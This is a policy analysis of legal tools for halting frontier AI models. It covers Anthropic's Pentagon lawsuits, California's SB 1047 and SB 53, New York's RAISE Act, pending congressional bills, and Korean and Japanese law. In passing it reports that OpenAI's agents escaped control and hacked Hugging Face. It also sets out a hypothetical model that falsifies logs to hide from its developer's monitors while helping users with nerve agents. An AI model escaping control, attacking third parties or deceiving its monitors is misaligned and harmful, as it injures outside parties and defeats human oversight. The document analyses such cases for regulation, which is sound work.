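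A developer could rely on *Vullo* if officials threatened it with an export ban unless its model stopped criticising the president. The case would help much less if officials asked it to delay a model that was unusually good at hacking, as they reportedly did with GPT-5.6. The developer would have to prove that officials made a threat and that their target was speech. Even if it won, it might not receive damages. After the Supreme Court's ruling in *Vullo*, an appeals court held that the New York official was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

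### Anthropic's lawsuits over the supply-chain-risk label

The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic has led to the most detailed rulings so far on how the Constitution protects an AI developer from the government. The rulings concern the Pentagon's refusal to buy as a customer, not a ban on sales to the public, but the judges used many of the rules they would apply to a halt order.

The two sides had been arguing since autumn 2025 over Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth gave the company three days to drop the limits. He threatened to label it a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without them.

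Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March under two statutes. Challenges under one of the statutes go directly to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite results.

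#### The California ruling

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. According to her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the government's whole justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to support. The main risk described in the memo was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it had no access to the model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary.

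Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The memo cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and the punishments came a day after its chief executive publicly refused the Pentagon's terms. The judge relied partly on *Vullo* to reject the argument that a contract dispute could not involve protected speech. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether cancelling a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional.

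She also found a breach of due process, because Anthropic learned the factual basis for the label only through the lawsuit. The government could have corrected its misunderstanding of the technology by asking the company first, and no urgency justified skipping that step. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

#### The D.C. Circuit ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on the other statute. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that excluding Claude was a serious penalty, but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. A long extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) shows that the majority relied on the timeline. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in July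 2025, kept negotiating after Anthropic's chief executive published an essay on AI weapons in January, and acted only when the negotiations failed.

The judges also disagreed about what the statute means. It defines a supply chain risk as the danger that someone will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that this covers only hostile acts. The majority read "manipulate" to mean arranging or controlling something, with or without a bad motive. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Katsas's conclusion that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised.

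Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant to stop "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor could become a security risk merely by enforcing the limits in its own contract. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

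On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned the full D.C. Circuit for a rehearing, complaining that the Pentagon had justified skipping advance notice with "a single conclusory sentence" about urgency (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would agree to rehear the case because the court had overturned three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

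#### What the rulings mean for a halt order

The D.C. Circuit's decision offers only limited support for a halt order. Judge Katsas reasoned that the First Amendment did not require the Pentagon to continue a contract it considered dangerous. When the government stops a company from selling to everyone else, it acts as a regulator, not a customer, and cannot rely on that reasoning. Judge Lin made the same distinction when she refused to apply the extra deference courts allow in contract cases to Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic.

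Both rulings suggest that officials should write down their technical reasons before they act and keep insults out of the announcement. They also show that quick relief is hard to get. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while it heard the case. Clearinghouse reports that the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's need to choose its AI suppliers during an active conflict. A court might also refuse to suspend a halt order, and the developer could lose its customers before it won its case.

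### How to write a halt law that would survive

Congress could avoid the arguments about presidential power and the major questions doctrine by expressly authorising a regulator to halt models, as some current bills would. The law would still have to respect developers' and users' constitutional rights.

Clear criteria would do the most to protect a halt order from constitutional challenge. The law should name the danger and the evidence required, such as repeatable tests showing that a model gives a non-expert substantial help in making a chemical weapon, beyond what other available sources offer. A law that let officials stop any "unsafe" model would invite claims of favouritism and censorship. The criteria should not mention political opinions or the developer's public statements. They will also go out of date, and Mark and Scher warn that ordinary rule-making may be too slow for AI. Congress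 could expressly let the regulator update the technical thresholds.

The order should expire quickly unless a judge extends it. The regulator should have to go to court within days, as a censor must under *Freedman*, instead of waiting for the developer to sue. If some of the evidence is classified, the judge can read it in private while the developer gets a summary detailed enough to respond to. Secrecy would be easy to justify, since publishing the evidence might reveal how to make the weapon.

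The government should also have to prove that the danger is real and that a milder measure, such as better filters or limiting the model to verified customers, would not be enough. That would answer the objection that a shutdown blocks far more speech than necessary. It would also make the regulator test the developer's proposed fix before asking for more time. Anthropic needed 19 days in June to train a new safeguard and get its models back, so a 14-day order that a judge could extend once would have been long enough.

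## Shutdown rules in California's vetoed SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required frontier developers to be able to shut down their models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California later enacted a milder law, SB 53, and New York enacted the RAISE Act. Neither requires an off switch or gives officials the power to halt a model.

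### What SB 1047 meant by a shutdown

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. It also covered a model made by retraining a covered one, if the retraining took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds but not the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation.

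A "full shutdown" meant stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of every version the developer controlled, including copies and modified versions. So a developer that published a model's weights would have needed a way to turn off its own service, but not the copies on other people's computers.

The bill would have required the developer to have this capability before training began, so the off switch would have existed throughout development and internal deployment. When using it, the developer would have had to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. If a power company relied on the model to run its grid, for instance, the developer might have warned the company first or shut the model down in stages. The bill did not specify how much disruption would justify leaving a dangerous model running.

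SB 1047 would have left the decision to shut down to the developer. The developer would have had to describe in detail, in a written safety protocol, when it would shut down, and then follow that protocol. No state official could have ordered a shutdown directly.

The state could have sought a shutdown indirectly, through the courts. The bill would have banned a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical weapon. The ban would also have applied to most internal uses other than training and testing. If a developer broke the ban, the attorney general could have sued and asked a judge for an injunction, a court order to stop.

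The bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so in the nerve-agent case the attorney general would have needed evidence that the model provided more than that. A test comparing people who used the model with people who used only a search engine would have been much more useful in court than a transcript of an alarming answer.

Cloud companies would also have needed to be able to promptly shut down the machines running a customer's models if that customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. This could have helped if a developer lost control of its own systems, but the bill did not let officials order the cloud company to act either.

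### Penalties, and what changed in August 2024

The attorney general could have sought damages and a civil penalty as well as an injunction. For a first violation, the penalty would have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for a later violation. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum would have been $10 million, or $30 million for a later violation.

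Those penalties would have applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Legislators added this condition in August 2024, a few weeks after Anthropic asked them to remove enforcement that could begin before any harm occurred. They did not apply the condition to injunctions. If a developer had trained a model without an off switch and nothing had gone wrong, the attorney general could have asked a judge to order the developer to build one, but probably could not have obtained a fine.

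The August amendments also removed the proposed regulator. An early version of the bill would have created a state entity to oversee the development of powerful models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Legislators replaced it with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The board would have approved regulations, including updates to the computing thresholds, but could not have ordered a shutdown. The attorney general would have enforced the bill and received reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, but would have had no specialist agency to test the models.

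### The objections and the veto

Developers of open-weight models had the most specific complaint. The shutdown duty covered only the copies they controlled, but they also had to take reasonable care to prevent modified versions of a model from enabling a critical harm, even when strangers had made the changes and the developer could no longer fix those versions. The bill's supporters replied that it required reasonable care, not a guarantee, and excluded harms that the developer's own release had not materially enabled. This answered only part of the complaint, because if tests showed that anyone could quickly remove a model's safeguards, reasonable care might have meant not publishing the weights.

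Business groups opposed the bill more broadly. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that it would have "stifled AI innovation" and endangered California's position as the industry's global hub. Many opponents also objected to holding a company liable before its model had hurt anyone. Scott Wiener, the San Francisco Democrat who wrote the bill, replied that governments had a history of waiting for technology to do harm and then wringing their hands, Engadget reported.

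Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting. He did not criticise the shutdown duty. He wanted rules based on evidence of how AI was developing, but he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe and accepted that California might need to act alone.

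Senator Scott Wiener noted that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the required safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, disclosing it to the state and following it. Newsom's point about size was harder to answer, because even if the state agency had lowered the computing threshold, the bill would not have covered a model that cost less than $100 million to train unless someone had made it by retraining a covered model.

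### What California and New York enacted

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main provisions drew on recommendations from a group of experts he had convened, according to Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) still selects models by computing power, which Newsom had objected to, and keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations. It has no cost threshold, but it puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

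Those developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal deployment. The law does not forbid them to release a dangerous model.

New York came closer to a release ban. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it. She had complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which replaced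 the text, follows SB 53 closely and omits the ban. The amendments also lowered the maximum fines, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as amended (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
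| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives ordinary reports | Attorney general | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty for a developer | 10% of the model's training computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Developer must be able to shut down | Yes | No | No |
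| Attorney general can seek an injunction under the law itself | Yes | No | No |
| Start date | None | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Neither law lets the state stop a model directly. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. But both laws leave the state's other legal remedies in place, so an attorney general can still go to court to seek them.

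The RAISE Act bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the new office's costs. This section resembles a licensing rule, but it gives the office no power to reject a statement because the model is dangerous. The statement mainly covers the company's identity, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid costs.

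Unlike its Californian counterpart, the New York office can write rules that require more reporting, including information about what happened after an incident. Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### California's case against OpenAI

The first major test of SB 53 came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials concluded the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

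Most of SB 53's categories of "critical safety incident" require that someone was hurt, or that a disaster killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or caused more than $1 billion in damage. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

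SB 1047 defined incidents more broadly, including those in which a model acted on its own, other than at a user's request, and demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Under that definition, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack within 72 hours of learning about it. Wiener told Pho that Newsom had been wrong to prefer the narrower law. According to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026), OpenAI asked in August for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards".

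Despite the gap in SB 53, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (2026) reports that he sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November.

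The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment while assuring the public that it had them under control. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

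According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The court has not decided whether these allegations are true. An attorney general may have to ask a judge to enforce a subpoena that has not been adequately answered.

The complaint's heading cites California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, not SB 53. The unfair competition law lets a judge stop unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and the public nuisance law lets a judge order a company to end a condition that endangers a considerable number of people. Judges disagree about how far public nuisance law applies to commercial products. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld a claim against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes despite knowing its dangers, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court rejected a claim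 against an opioid maker.

Bonta may have a stronger argument than the plaintiffs had in the opioid case, because OpenAI was running the agents itself when they attacked Hugging Face. An injunction could require stronger containment and monitoring, or stop certain tests until OpenAI puts those safeguards in place. An order to withdraw the company's public models would be harder to justify, since the complaint focuses on experimental ones.

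### A critical safety incident, step by step

Suppose a developer discovers that a model it already sells has been falsifying logs to hide from the company's monitors that it was giving users detailed help with nerve agents. Nobody has been hurt, but this would probably count as a critical safety incident under SB 53, because the model deceived its developer in a way that increased the risk of a catastrophe.

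If the developer finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, for example because a user is buying the ingredients, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority such as the police. Otherwise it has 15 days to report to the Office of Emergency Services. The report must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer does not have to attach the logs or let anyone test the model, and it can keep the model online in the meantime.

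The office must review the report. It can ask the developer questions, but SB 53 does not let it compel answers or order changes. It can pass the report to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, after considering risks to trade secrets and national security. Sending it to the federal government might achieve the most, since the Commerce Department could try to use export controls, as it did in June.

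The attorney general could then seek a fine of up to $1 million under SB 53 if the developer had promised in its framework to withdraw a model in these circumstances and had not done so. A developer that had promised only to "consider appropriate measures" might not have violated SB 53, however dangerous its model was.

To get the model offline, the attorney general would have to sue under an older law and ask for a temporary order. A California judge can grant one within a day or so if the danger is clear. A breach of SB 53 would help, because the unfair competition law lets a judge stop business practices that violate other laws. Without a breach or a misleading statement, the state would have to rely mainly on public nuisance law, and the developer could also argue that the order violated its right to free speech.

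The governor has one faster but untested option. During a declared state of emergency, California law lets the governor use the state's full power to protect public health and safety, as Newsom did when he closed businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic. A governor could try to use this power to order the developer to stop serving the model in California. But the law requires a disaster or "extreme peril" to declare an emergency, and the developer would argue that a model that had not yet hurt anyone did not meet that standard.

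## Bills in Congress that would let a regulator block a model

Three proposals in Congress, none of which is law, would directly give the federal government the power to stop a model. California and New York don't give officials that power, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department had to rely on a disputed reading of export-control law to stop one.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is sponsoring a revised version of the FRONTIER Act, which she and a Republican first introduced in July. On 2 December, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft, a text that sponsors circulate for comment before they introduce a bill. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to Targeted News Service.

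All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Schiff | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
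| Republican sponsor | No | No | Yes (Maloy) |
| How the government stops a release | Blocks a dangerous model | Withholds approval | Blocks a dangerous model, or issues an emergency halt |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Approval required before release | Yes |
| Limits on the growth of capabilities | No | No | Yes |

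### Approval in advance, or a block when danger appears

Under the MONITOR Act, an advanced model would need approval before release, as a new drug does. In the nerve-agent case, officials who doubted the developer's safeguards could withhold approval until the developer convinced them. Hashim and colleagues see the bill as formalising what the Trump administration already does through informal requests.

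The FRONTIER Act would leave a developer free to release a model unless the government stepped in, so much depends on what officials would have to find. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of the following:

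- give help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

The July bill would have let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model, even one its developer used only internally, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The bill defines an "imminent catastrophic risk", presumably the kind that would justify such an order, as one that is "present or impending". On a plain reading, a risk could meet this definition even if no attack was impending. That would help the government in the nerve-agent case, where it might know that a model could help a poisoner but not whether any poisoner was ready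 to use it. British ministers would find it harder to use their emergency powers in that case.

The July bill also counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face would probably have qualified, although it fell outside California's SB 53. State attorneys general could choose to receive developers' reports.

Some of the bill's other definitions are more favourable to developers. Independent organisations would assess whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk enough for each model's expected benefits to outweigh it. A developer could therefore argue that a model's value to medical research justified some risk of misuse. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous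 models with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

### The SAFE draft's early halt power and long delay

Once fully in force, the SAFE draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, internal or public. Models would have to meet the government's safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have a clearer legal basis for seeking damages.

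Most of these measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest problem. At the pace AISI measured, the hacking tasks that models can finish would become about twelve times longer before the main provisions took effect.

The secretary's power to issue emergency halts would start almost immediately. Jacobs described it as a targeted power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). For the first year and a half, however, the secretary would lack the embedded evaluators who could best show when to order a halt. Officials would still depend on voluntary testing, developers' disclosures and whistleblowers. A developer that refused to let CAISI test its model might avoid a halt because nobody in government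 knew enough about the danger.

A developer could also dispute whether a danger is "immediate." The secretary could easily show that it was if a model were already attacking hospitals. But if a model could explain how to make a nerve agent and nobody had yet asked it to, the developer would argue that the danger was serious but not immediate.

The sponsors also promised civil penalties and due process, but they did not say in their November announcement how large the penalties would be, how long a halt could last or how a developer could appeal. Those details would matter in a constitutional challenge. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

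### Limits on how fast models improve

The SAFE draft is the first bill to directly address the pace of AI development, according to Hashim and colleagues. It would let CAISI require a company to set and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what goes into developing its models. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

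This would be a major change for CAISI, which currently cannot compel a company even to respond to it. It would also let the government act before a dangerous model existed. The other two bills mainly provide for assessing whether a particular model is safe enough, and by then the developer has already trained it and may be using it internally.

A limit on capabilities would be hard to enforce because developers often don't know what a model can do until they have trained and tested it. If a model exceeded the limit, CAISI would have to decide whether the company had to stop using it or only slow down its next project. A limit on inputs such as computing power would be easier to check in advance, but a company that found a more efficient training method could make rapid progress while staying within the limit.

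### Government testers or private ones

The SAFE draft relies on government evaluators, while the other two bills rely on independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that examine a developer's models and safety practices. The July FRONTIER Act would have required these organisations to get a licence, show that they were independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding. An organisation could have lost its licence if models it had verified proved too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would have given organisations a reason to report problems even to developers they wanted to keep as clients.

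Private testers could draw on more specialists than a small agency can hire. But the market for private testing barely exists, and the United States has only about five frontier developers. With so few developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on OpenAI's regulatory proposals.

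Government testers would be independent of developers but not of the president, as the White House's interventions at CAISI in 2026 showed. A law that relies on their findings to justify taking a company's product off the market would need to protect the testers from political pressure.

### Other proposals

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, after the Hugging Face hack. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Unlike California's vetoed SB 1047, it would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown if the department considered a system capable of catastrophic harm (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS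 Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*).

U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an older Senate bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require approval before release, as the MONITOR Act would. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that the Energy Department would test advanced systems, and developers could not put them on the market until they met its safety criteria. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day, according to the security company ObjectSecurity. At that minimum, a company with annual revenue of $20 billion could break the law for a whole year and lose less than 2% of its revenue, so much would depend on how far the penalty exceeded the minimum. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have also proposed daily penalties.

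On 10 September 2026, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that a bipartisan group of senators might introduce a bill the following week. Four days later, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, cited a Reuters report that negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws. The draft was not among the three serious frontier AI bills that Hashim and colleagues counted in early December.

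Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. As reported, that list omits chemical weapons, so the government could not use the power in the nerve-agent case. Evaluators would have to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

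Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies" that the company had promoted since June. Anthropic recently dealt with an order that had no clear standard, which may explain why it wants a narrow one.

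### For and against a licence

A licence is most useful when officials are unsure whether a model is dangerous. Developers that need approval have a reason to supply the evidence, which a regulator might not be able to gather in time if it had to prove the danger itself. A licence with published rules could also be fairer than the informal requests that developers now receive.

The main practical objection is that a regulator can only review models as fast as its staff can test them. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that a requirement for testing before release would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows. If CAISI had to approve every frontier model on its 2026 budget, it would either delay useful products for months, including for hospitals and security teams, or approve dangerous ones without looking closely.

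Industry critics object to the cost and intrusion of regulation even when a bill doesn't require a licence. The discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act included audits and fines of $1 million per violation, and critics complained of its "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Large companies can absorb such costs more easily than small ones, so limiting the rules to the biggest developers, as the July FRONTIER Act did for its independent assessments, partly answers this objection.

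Requiring approval before public release would also not have prevented the Hugging Face hack, because OpenAI was still testing the models involved. The SAFE draft would require testing before internal deployment, which comes earlier, but an agent can escape during those tests. Schiff (2026), *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, calls for independent monitors inside AI companies. They might notice such a failure as it happened, whereas a licensing office waiting for an application could not.

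A power to block releases requires fewer staff than a licensing system, since officials can concentrate on the models that worry them, but any model they overlook can be released. A combination might work best, with approval required only for models that test above a set threshold for dangerous abilities, and an emergency power to block any other model.

### Prospects in the next Congress

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Democrats will control the new Congress, according to Hashim and colleagues, so they will decide which bills get hearings. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would be in line to chair it. In October she published her own framework for addressing catastrophic AI risks (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

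Democrats will still need Republican votes to pass these bills. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump could veto a bill that conflicted with his preference for voluntary cooperation. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

State law may be the hardest issue to settle. The July FRONTIER Act had three Republican sponsors, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. It would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosures for frontier models, while mostly leaving states free to regulate how people use AI, according to a supportive analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical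 Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the override and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

Trahan's revision would leave stronger state laws in force and has no Republican sponsor, though she says she is still talking to Obernolte. This suggests some Republicans would want a federal override of state laws in return for their votes. But Maloy, the Republican behind the SAFE draft, praised it for leaving room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

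Even if the SAFE draft became law in July 2027, most of its measures would not start until January 2029, when Trump's term ends. Until then, his commerce secretary would decide whether to use the emergency power.

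## Enforcement powers in South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, lets the science ministry demand a developer's records, enter its offices and order it to stop breaking the law. But the maximum fine for disobeying is 30 million won, about $20,000. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 sets no fines and gives the government no power to issue orders.

### What the Korean Act covers

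Most of the Korean Act's duties depend on what people use AI for. The Act defines a system as "high-impact" if the system could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in a listed field. In CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the listed fields include energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, hiring, loans and the grading of schoolchildren. A company offering such a system must manage its risks, keep it under human supervision and be able to explain its results as far as the technology allows. The Act also requires companies to label the output of generative AI.

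A chatbot that explains chemistry to the public is in none of these fields. The important provision for the nerve-agent case is Article 32, which applies to the largest models regardless of use. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

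The day before the Act took effect, the president signed the decree that sets the threshold for Article 32. The article applies only to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same figure as in California's SB 53 and ten times the EU's. But Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, reports that the system must also use state-of-the-art technology and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on people's basic rights. A developer whose model meets the compute threshold could therefore still dispute that Article 32 applies by arguing that the model doesn't pose such a risk.

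In September 2025 the government thought that no model in the world met the standard, but it expected some to do so soon, according to the newspaper Asia Economy. The research group Epoch AI had already estimated that xAI's Grok 4 used several times the required computing power. The leading models of late 2026 have probably passed that threshold too. Asia Economy reported that the ministry can adjust the threshold.

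Officials presented these safety duties as a world first, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The claim is somewhat overstated, since the EU's duties for models with systemic risk had applied since August 2025 and SB 53 since the start of January.

### Investigations, orders and the fine

Article 40 lets the minister investigate after learning of a possible breach of the labelling, safety or high-impact rules, or after receiving a complaint about one. The ministry can make the company submit documents and can send officials into its offices to inspect records.

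The ministry added this article on the day a parliamentary subcommittee approved the bill in November 2024. Asia Economy reported that officials told lawmakers they needed it for problems such as deepfake crimes, and that it passed without much discussion. This may explain why the article is written for inspecting paperwork. It has no equivalent of the EU's detailed rules on giving testers access to a model, its source code or its weights.

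If the investigation confirms a breach, the minister can order the company to stop or correct it. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes this more broadly, as a power to suspend a service that threatens safety. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum, the order follows a confirmed violation, so danger alone is not enough. In the nerve-agent case, the minister could argue that the developer failed to meet its Article 32 duty to reduce the risk. The developer could reply that it had assessed the risk and added filters, and that the Act does not require perfect filters.

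The Future of Privacy Forum lists three grounds for a fine in South Korea: ignoring an order, failing to tell users about high-impact or generative AI, and failing to appoint a required local representative. Breaking the safety duty is not on the list, so a developer that never assessed its model's risks could be fined only if the minister investigated and ordered an assessment, and the developer ignored the order. Refusing to hand over documents is not listed either, though in the EU it can bring the maximum fine.

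A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $20,000, the amount of the Korean fine, in about half a minute. The EU could fine the same company up to $600 million, or 30,000 times as much. The Korean fine might matter to a small start-up, but a large developer would obey an order only for other reasons, such as protecting its reputation or winning Korean companies and public bodies as customers.

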